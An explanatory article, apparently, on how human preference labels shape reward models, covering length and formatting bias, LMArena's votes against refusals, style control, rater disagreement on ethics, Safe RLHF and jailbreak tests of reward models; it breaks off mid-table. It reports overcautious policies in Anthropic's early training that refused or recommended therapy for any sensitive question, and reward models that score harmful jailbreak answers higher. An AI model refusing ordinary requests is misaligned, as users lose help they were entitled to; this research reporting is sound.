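Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. A preference is measurable if it concerns something that differs between the paired answers, and expressed if it predicts which answer the raters chose. If both answers in every pair used bullet points, nobody could tell from the labels whether raters liked them.

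The way a dataset's creators produced the answers affects what it can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, which differed in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differed mostly in content. For example, one answer might suggest a luxury hotel and another a cheap one.

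The same distinction explains the coherence result in HelpSteer2. Among the seven datasets, coherent and fluent language appeared as a feature only in Tulu 3, where it raised the win rate by 43 points. Tulu 3's labels come mainly from a language model, so this is weak evidence of what people prefer. But the feature's absence from the other six datasets suggests that coherence varied too little there to be detected, not that raters were indifferent to it.

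Movva and colleagues point out that a feature can predict raters' choices without causing them. Their regression controls for word count but not for the amount of useful information, and an answer in list form may contain more separate suggestions. A reward model trained on these choices can still learn the feature, whether or not raters cared about it.

### Votes against refusals

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a public website where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The strongest preference in its data was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, one model had refused a request for sexual or otherwise harmful content and the other had usually complied. Visitors overwhelmingly voted for the model that had not refused.

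A refusal is an extreme case of not giving users what they asked for, so this may be the ordinary preference for direct answers applied to requests that a model should turn down. Answers that avoided sexual content also lost 14 points, and the effect remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so a dislike of being refused doesn't fully explain it. Anthropic's raters had the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, where complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

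The researchers trained a small reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. It got 8.9% of the safety questions right, while guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the winner, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions.

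This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and measured the result. It shows that a limited number of votes caused much of the damage to the reward model, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. The new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing a vote also replaces the user's judgement with the researcher's, which is easy to defend for plainly harmful requests but harder for borderline ones.

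The same votes also affect LMArena's public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to raise its expected share of votes against a previously equal opponent from half to about two-thirds.

### How strong is the preference for length?

Concern about length is older than most of these datasets. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) made the best-known case for it. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), that paper found that the chosen answers in preference datasets were disproportionately long, so reward models could treat length as a sign of quality.

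More recent studies often find that human raters prefer longer answers only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length in characters and its helpfulness rating was 0.08. Overall figures like these can hide larger effects, because raters may strongly prefer a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to the next.

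Extra words may add less value as answers get longer. Between NVIDIA's two datasets, the average answer tripled from 497 to 1,493 characters, and the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Short answers often leave out something useful, so they have more to gain from added text than full answers do. The prompts and raters also changed, so this is only a plausible reading.

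LMArena's researchers compared the effects of length, headings, bold text and lists on the site's rankings, and found that length mattered most. This seems to conflict with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found for formatting on the same site. But the two analyses measured formatting differently. LMArena's researchers counted specific elements, while Movva and colleagues used a feature learned from whole answers, which could also reflect how well organised the answers are.

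### Adjusting a ranking for style

These researchers belonged to LMSYS, the group that then ran the site. They were trying to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment known as style control, which adds the style differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁s₁ + γ₂s₂ + γ₃s₃ + γ₄s₄)

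Here r(A) and r(B) are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each s is the difference between the answers in one of the four style features, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The calculation estimates the strengths and weights together, then ranks the models by strength alone.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If 0.30 of that total comes from X's answers usually being longer, the remaining 0.11 means X would win only about 53% of votes between answers of equal length. When LMSYS made this adjustment with the real votes, the ranking of the models changed.

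Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the idea in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by adding the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer, after noticing that newer models on the site were more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar adjustment to AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges the answers. It estimates which answer the judge would prefer if both were the same length. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge had favoured long answers more than Chatbot Arena's human voters did.

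Style control estimates a separate strength for each model, so a model that is both better and wordier doesn't automatically make length look valuable. The weight for length depends mainly on whether each model does better with its longer answers across repeated matchups between the same two models. But a model may write more when it has more to say, and then the formula still counts some of its knowledge as style. Arena acknowledges this kind of problem in its work on tone, where positive language may accompany better answers.

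### Could length and structure be real quality?

Much of this "bias" is arguably good judgement. A longer answer may include a step that a shorter one left out, and a list makes steps easier to follow in order. One Community Alignment rater chose a plan for a long bicycle tour because the list made the route easier to understand, so the format was part of what made the answer useful.

Attempts to remove the effect of length support this defence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which Bu and colleagues (2025) tried two methods, including balancing the training data so that chosen answers were not longer on average. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward. But the reward models became worse at predicting preferences overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. The methods evidently removed some information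 about quality.

In controlled experiments, Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that language models tend to rate longer answers higher because those answers contain more information. This doesn't settle what human raters respond to.

The defence is weaker where raters can't judge the content. Someone who doesn't know whether a medical answer is right may take its length and tidy headings as signs that the writer knew the subject. Their preference is then a guess about accuracy, which becomes less reliable once training has taught a model to write long answers with headings for every prompt.

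Existing votes can't fully separate these explanations, because the longer answer usually differs from the shorter one in content too. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses LMArena votes to build a test set of pairs in which one answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, but lost. These pairs show that voters sometimes choose against length and formatting, and they make a hard test for reward models. They can't show how often voters do this, because the test set includes only pairs where the shorter answer won.

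An experiment would have to change one thing at a time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models this way, using school mathematics problems whose solutions can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. It treats length as a bias only if a reward model prefers a wrong answer because it is longer, and doesn't require the model to ignore length.

The same approach would work with human raters and ordinary questions. Suppose that a user asks how to descale a kettle, and researchers prepare four answers:

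- **Short:** five useful steps in 60 words.
- **Padded:** the same five steps in 120 words.
- **Fuller:** the five steps plus quantities and a safety warning, also in 120 words.
- **List:** the words of the short answer, set out as bullet points.

If raters prefer the padded answer to the short one, they are rewarding length itself. The padded and fuller answers are equally long, so raters who prefer the fuller one are rewarding information. Comparing the list with the short answer isolates the effect of layout. The researchers would need many such questions and should show the answers in random order, since NVIDIA's raters chose the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%).

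Even then, a preference for the list would not show that the list was better. To test that, the researchers could give each version to a different group of people and have them descale a kettle. If the people with the list made fewer mistakes or finished sooner, its layout would be an improvement, and a reward model should score the list higher.

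## What happens when raters disagree about ethics, or when ethics conflicts with helpfulness?

Disagreements about ethics are harder for raters to accept than disagreements about style. A rater who dislikes bullet points can usually put up with them, but the answer one rater likes best on an ethical question may be one that another would forbid.

Suppose that a user writes, "My father has dementia and refuses his tablets. How can I hide them in his food?" A chatbot could reply in three ways:

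- **Full answer:** instructions for crushing the tablets and a list of foods that mask the taste.
- **Cautious answer:** advice to ask a pharmacist first, because crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver the whole dose at once, followed by a few suggestions.
- **Refusal:** a statement that the chatbot can't help to medicate someone in secret.

Raters could object to the full answer for different reasons, which an ordinary preference label doesn't record. One rater might believe these tablets are dangerous to crush, which a pharmacist could check. Another might accept that the risk is small but think an overdose would be too serious to chance. A third might think it is wrong to trick a patient into taking medicine, however safe the tablets are.

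### Three datasets that record disagreement

Three datasets make such disagreements easier to study. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), large groups of people judged the safety of the same conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts.

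| | DICES | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 123 people in the US for one set; 173 in the US and India for another | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Material | 350 and 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Conversations that began with a set prompt or the rater's own |
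| Judgement | Yes, no or unsure on 16 or 24 safety questions | A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Choice of the best of four answers |

DICES raters answered specific questions, such as whether a conversation contained misinformation or incited hatred. Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's raters no definition of a good answer. They asked each rater to have two conversations on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. They told the models to limit replies to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

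### Disagreement about facts and severity

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so roughly two-thirds of its scores fell between 28 and 80. Participants therefore agreed much more about the importance of factuality than about that of value alignment. They might still disagree about which answers are factual, since crowdworkers in other studies accepted accuracy as a criterion but missed most of the errors.

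DICES gives some evidence about how strictly raters judge safety. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any safety question. In the set of 350 conversations, just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. Google's in-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

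Random mistakes would probably not be so one-sided, so the experts seem to have had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe. But they may also have noticed more, since they write the company's rating guidelines, while the typical rater spent two minutes on a conversation and all its questions. Only the experts graded how harmful each conversation was, so we can't tell directly from the data whether ordinary raters saw the same harm and thought it less serious. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless ratings and badly designed questions, although they had removed 19 raters for poor work.

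They also compared agreement within ethnic groups, and the result depended on the measure. By a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By two measures of how concentrated the answers were, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Only 13 multiracial raters remained after the filtering, so these comparisons are weak evidence about such groups in general.

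Most labelling projects have only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. With so few, the label can depend on which raters are chosen. If 40% of people would call the full answer about the tablets unsafe, the majority of a random panel of three would call it unsafe 35% of the time.

### Disagreement about values

PRISM's raters ranked the 21 models differently depending on where they lived and what they talked about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that the leading models often changed places between random samples of 100 people.

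Most people preferred another model to even the best choice for the US sample. When participants saw it beside three other models picked at random, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance. The ratings also reflect accuracy and style.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting small groups choose a model for everybody. Groups of only men or only white people tended to choose models that suited others less well. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that were slightly better on average for the whole US sample than those chosen by representative panels of 100, but worse for non-white participants.

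Zhang and colleagues measured values more directly. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries as Community Alignment. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers to each. Most of the prompts tested where people fall on one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For example, if a user is struggling with a loss, one answer might suggest turning to their faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

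In every country, people's choices were spread across both scales, with the largest number near the middle. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. The models may match people more closely than this figure suggests, because the main analysis leaves out cases where people chose an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and those people may have been content with the usual values.

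This uniformity limits which preferences raters can express through their labels. When four answers were sampled from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of sets, and at least one emphasised security in 30%. A rater who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one. With the deliberately varied answers used for Community Alignment, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

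They then tested whether training could teach a model any of the four kinds of values. With ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed the intended values more strongly than the original models in only about half of comparisons, no more than chance would predict. With the varied answers, they did so in about 70% to 90%. An AI judge chose the preferred answers in this experiment, so the results show what models can learn from preference labels but don't measure what people want.

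### Which criterion should win?

Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict for a single rater. The full answer does what the user asked, while the refusal gives no dangerous instructions, though the user may crush the tablets anyway. To rank the two, the rater has to know which criterion comes first.

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters opposite instructions at different stages. During training they put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues said was what they really cared about. The evaluation guidelines allowed an exception. Raters should choose the more helpful output if all of these conditions held:

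- It was much more helpful than the other output.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people most affected by the task. If they couldn't tell which one that was, they marked a tie.

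The question about tablets involves medical advice, so the exception doesn't apply and evaluation raters should prefer the cautious answer. But a rater labelling training data, where helpfulness came first, could reasonably have chosen the full answer. The reward model would then have learned to favour an answer that raters later marked down, even if everyone had followed their instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions about refusals. Different products can tolerate different risks, so developers might want to adjust what a model refuses. Ouyang and colleagues also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing innocent ones.

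The guidelines rank the criteria but leave raters to decide what counts as "much" or "slightly." Raters who accept the same rule can still apply it differently if they disagree about how serious a harm is.

### Training on both kinds of label

Anthropic's experience suggests that the worry about needless refusals was justified. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* answer. Training then treated the other answer as the better one.

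Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of labels, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, with the same total number of labels each time. A model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because a reward model that has seen only helpfulness labels learns to favour answers that do what the user asks, and those answers should rank lower when the user asks for help robbing a bank.

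Mixtures worked much better, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness count ten times as much in the loss, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% for their smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for their largest (52 billion). They suggest that a large model can first recognise whether a request is harmful and then apply the appropriate standard.

A later test used the same Anthropic data. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell gave reward models a safe and a harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also tested the models on ordinary helpfulness comparisons:

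| Labels used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Chose the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In this study, the model trained only on harmlessness judged helpfulness at chance level, whereas Bai and colleagues had found worse-than-chance accuracy. The conflict between the criteria is clear in both studies, but its size depends on the model and the test. Training on mixed labels produced a compromise between the criteria, but the resulting model still misjudged about a quarter of the jailbreaks.

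Early in Anthropic's project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to harmlessness being easier to satisfy than helpfulness. A policy can get an excellent harmlessness score by learning to recognise harmful requests and reply "I can't answer that", while there is no such shortcut to being helpful.

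The way Bai and colleagues collected labels made this problem worse. Crowdworkers always chose the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from there, so the data contained many examples of what not to do and few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts when training the policy, and advised other developers to have raters choose the best answer instead of the worst.

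### Meta's two reward models

Meta handled the conflict between helpfulness and safety in Llama 2 by training a separate reward model for each. It also had raters mark whether each answer in the safety comparisons was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18% of the pairs, both answers were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%. Meta assumed that safer answers are better, so it discarded pairs in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. This made the data more consistent but also removed every case where a rater thought that helpfulness justified the risk.

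Meta trained each of the two reward models on some of the other's data, so they were not completely separate. On safety comparisons, the helpfulness model predicted raters' choices almost as well as the safety model did (62.8% against 64.5%). The difference was larger on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of choices and the safety model 56.2%.

While training the policy, Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer:

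score = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

An answer with a safety score of 0.14 therefore received a reward of 0.14, however useful it was. On a prompt without a tag, an answer with a safety score of 0.16 was scored only on its helpfulness. Meta chose the threshold using its safety test data, where 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it.

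The tag can change which response wins on a borderline request. If Meta had tagged the question about tablets as risky, the refusal could have beaten the cautious answer with a slightly higher safety score, because helpfulness would not have counted. Without a tag, the full answer could have won if its safety score was at least 0.15. The rule is simple and puts safety first on prompts Meta considered risky, but it never weighs a small gain in safety against a large loss of helpfulness.

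### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, describes a method that weighs helpfulness against harmlessness but has raters judge them separately. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This spares raters from deciding which criterion matters more. They can rank a full answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, and both judgements go into the data.

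The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings alone would leave the zero point of this scale arbitrary, as they do in any Bradley-Terry model. Dai and colleagues fixed it by using the safe and unsafe labels in the loss as well, so that unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below. The aim of training is then to

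maximise the average of R(x, y), while keeping the average of C(x, y) + d at or below 0

where R is the reward, C is the cost and d is a number the developer chooses. A higher d makes the limit stricter. To apply the limit, training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

average R − λ × (average C + d)

During training, the weight λ rises when the policy's answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are within the limit. Suppose the full answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while the cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.2 and d at 0, the full answer scores 1.8 and the cautious one 1.2. If the policy gives too many answers like the full one, λ rises, and once it passes 0.5 the cautious answer scores higher.

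Dai and colleagues used this method to train Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's first Llama, in three rounds. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and more harmless than the original. They also report that the method balanced the two criteria better than a fixed weight, which can overemphasise one of them throughout training.

The method's weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If the cost model scores nine answers at −1 and one at 8, the average is −0.1 and the policy passes. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit every answer but found that difficult with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit.

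*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address these problems. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is within the limit. RAD restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes an answer. All three still require someone to decide how much harm is acceptable.

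### How a reward model counts a split vote

Most developers who combine labels from many raters don't choose a rule for settling disagreements, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward model training applies one anyway. When labels depend on what they call "hidden context", a Bradley-Terry reward model puts answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives points by rank. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or whether the instructions were to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

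Suppose that raters fall into two groups when they judge the answers about the tablets:

| Share of raters | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Last choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal |
| 40% | Cautious answer | Refusal | Full answer |

The full answer beats the cautious answer by 60% to 40%, and it beats the refusal by the same margin. It would win an election decided by head-to-head contests. But its average Borda score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, while the cautious answer gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The refusal gets 0.4.

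An answer's Borda score is also the sum of its shares in the head-to-head contests. The cautious answer gets 0.4 against the full answer and 1 against the refusal, since everyone prefers it to the refusal. The reward model ranks the answers in the same order because minimizing the training loss makes each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. The answer with the most wins across all comparisons therefore gets the highest score.

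In this example, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for the cautious answer, 1.24 for the full answer and 0 for the refusal. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would prefer the cautious answer to the full one, but only 40% do. With one score per answer, it can't match the raters' preferences in all three pairwise comparisons. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give the cautious answer.

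The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets have only a few answers per prompt, and a reward model has to generalise across prompts. In a small simulation, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. With real labels, it is better to treat the result as a tendency.

### Is that a fault or a fair compromise?

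There is a good case for the cautious answer because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank the full answer last of the three. If the majority always won such disagreements, the same minority could get its least favourite answer each time.

However, this result depends on including the refusal, which almost nobody wants. Without it, the full answer beats the cautious one by 60% to 40%, and the reward model would score the full answer higher. The developer decides which answers raters compare, so it can change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Making comparisons with the refusal rare would also affect the result.

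The Borda count also rewards raters who misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's score would fall to 0.8, the refusal's would rise to 1.0, and the full answer would win with 1.2. Paid raters who each see a few pairs have little reason to do this and would find it hard to coordinate, but an organised group voting on a public website might manage it.

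The Borda count also doesn't reliably protect minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. With only two options, mentioning the grants or not, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. If mentioning the grants inconveniences 80% of users by one unit and benefits the other 20% by ten, the average benefit is 1.2 units, but comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, not by how much.

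Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. The ranking of answers is still correct under certain conditions, such as when the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer equally. They don't conclude that stronger feelings should always count for more, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

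The argument about fairness also depends on the 60% and the 40% being groups of people. In Anthropic's data, much of the disagreement comes from the two sets of instructions. Its crowdworkers made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If a reward model trained on these scores the more helpful response higher in a close case, the reason may be that Anthropic collected more helpfulness labels, rather than that one group of people outvoted another. A developer can change the proportions, or keep the criteria separate as Meta and Dai et al. did.

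### Scoring the disagreement itself

Separate models work only if the developer knows which criterion each rater used, and this isn't recorded when raters interpret the same instructions differently. For these cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The cautious answer would get a narrow range because everyone ranks it first or second, while the full answer would get a wide range.

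The width of the ranges can reveal hidden context. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels. Training on both lowered this to 53%, even though the data didn't indicate that there were two kinds of label.

A developer can also judge each answer by the low end of its range of scores, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly oppose. With one version of the method, the harmful answer scored higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end of the range, because when the same model was judged by its average scores, the harmful answer scored higher in 32.1% of jailbreaks. Siththaranjan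 and colleagues tested only which answers the reward models scored higher and did not train a chatbot with them.

This kind of caution suits disagreements about severity, where a few worried raters may have noticed a real danger. It is harder to justify when raters disagree about values. For example, a religious answer to someone in mourning may divide raters, and a reward model that avoids answers with a wide range of ratings would steer the policy towards bland condolences that neither believers nor non-believers would have chosen.

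A model could also give different people different answers, and both PRISM and Community Alignment include enough ratings per person to study this. This approach suits the mourner, who is most affected by the reply. It doesn't resolve the question about the tablets, because the user would be choosing how much risk and deception is acceptable for someone else.

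## Does the reward model learn the criteria that raters were given?

A reward model does not necessarily learn the criteria that raters were given. It is trained on prompts, answers and labels, but not on the rating guidelines. It lowers its loss by using anything in the text that predicts which answer raters chose. If raters usually choose accurate answers, and those answers also tend to be longer, then both accuracy and length predict the label, and the loss does not favour the one listed in the guidelines.

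### Accuracy and length in 100 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate answer and one that contains a false statement. In 80 of the pairs, the accurate answer is also longer.

| Pairs | Raters who judge only accuracy choose | Raters who judge only length choose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 where the accurate answer is longer | The accurate answer | The accurate answer |
| 20 where the accurate answer is shorter | The accurate answer | The false answer |

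Raters who looked only at length would still pick the accurate answer 80% of the time. A developer who compared their choices with an answer key might conclude that they were following the accuracy criterion and making a few mistakes. The developer can tell which criterion they used only from the 20 pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate, because raters following either criterion would label the other 80 identically.

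The same problem can arise even when the raters judge accuracy perfectly. A reward model that scores answers by length will predict 80 of the 100 labels. One that recognises accuracy perfectly will predict all 100, so training would favour accuracy. But a reward model has to detect false statements from the text, and it may do this badly. If it can identify the accurate answer in only 75% of pairs, whichever answer is longer, length is the better predictor, even though no rater cared about it. The model can use both clues, but when they conflict, it will predict more labels correctly by following length.

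### Predicting the choices of new raters

Developers often test a reward model by having it predict choices it hasn't seen. When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT's reward models across five groups of raters, the models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by groups left out of training, against 72.4% for groups that were included. The difference is small, so most of what the models had learned was common to the raters.

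However, raters' choices can share a pattern that isn't a criterion in the guidelines. In the example above, a reward model that scores only length would predict 80% of the choices in every group of accurate raters, including new groups. InstructGPT's five groups also worked from the same instructions for the same researchers, so the result provides little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people elsewhere.

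It is also hard to tell whether the 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models is close to the best possible or well below it. These raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They would agree that often if every pair of outputs split them 84 to 16, and a model that always chose the more popular output would then predict 84% of their choices. But they would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and then no model could predict more than 73% of their choices.

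### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change one feature of an answer, keep the rest the same, and see whether the score changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon. The jargon version of a sentence about exercise and blood pressure, for example, referred to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can accidentally introduce other changes, so they had the model undo the intended change in a second rewrite and compared the two rewritten texts. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

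The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The conflict rate was only about 15% for structure, so people largely shared the models' preference for lists, but it was more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

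All four reward models had trained on the same public dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer had list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that small advantage corresponds to a score 0.18 points higher. A reward model that learned the odds correctly would therefore choose the answer with jargon every time two answers were otherwise equal. This probably explains part of the models' disagreement with people, because the researchers counted which answer scored higher, not by how much.

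Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the rewritten answer lost. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a similar test that neutralises formatting, wordiness or tone in the winning answer and records whether the reward model then prefers the losing one.

These tests change features that shouldn't affect the score, but it is just as important to change features that should. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses worked solutions to mathematics problems and replaces only the final answer. A reward model that has learned accuracy should lower its score when a right answer becomes wrong and raise it when a wrong answer becomes right. The replacement is easy to make in mathematics because the result appears in one place, whereas a single false claim in an essay may run through several paragraphs.

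RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, varies both accuracy and style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), its creators made the losing answers to its chat questions by inserting factual errors into answers from GPT-4o. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the benchmark has easy pairs, where the better answer is also more elaborate; normal pairs, where the styles match; and hard pairs, where the worse answer is more elaborate. Hard pairs serve the same purpose as the 20 pairs in the example. The further a reward model's accuracy falls from easy pairs to hard ones, the more the model probably relies on style.

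### The 26% in SEAL

Researchers can also estimate how much each feature contributes to the scores of ordinary answers. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for two OpenAssistant reward models, using Anthropic's 2022 preference data, HH-RLHF. The first model was trained on three other datasets and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF, so comparing them shows what adding HH-RLHF changed. Both have 435 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

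GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features. Two were the intended criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which Revel and colleagues call "spoiler" features, included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₖfₖ

where each f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, each β is the number of points the feature adds, and α is a constant for each prompt. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points *lower* than a harmful one with otherwise identical features. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. The harmlessness criterion therefore left a clear mark on the reward model, at least as GPT-4 Turbo understood harmlessness.

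Revel and colleagues also measured "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the trained reward model gave a higher score to the answer that raters had rejected. It was 26%. The paper's abstract seems to limit this figure to the parts of the data where a language model disagreed with the raters, but the count covers all 160,800 pairs:

| Reward model without HH-RLHF | Reward model with HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with raters |
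|---|---|---|---|
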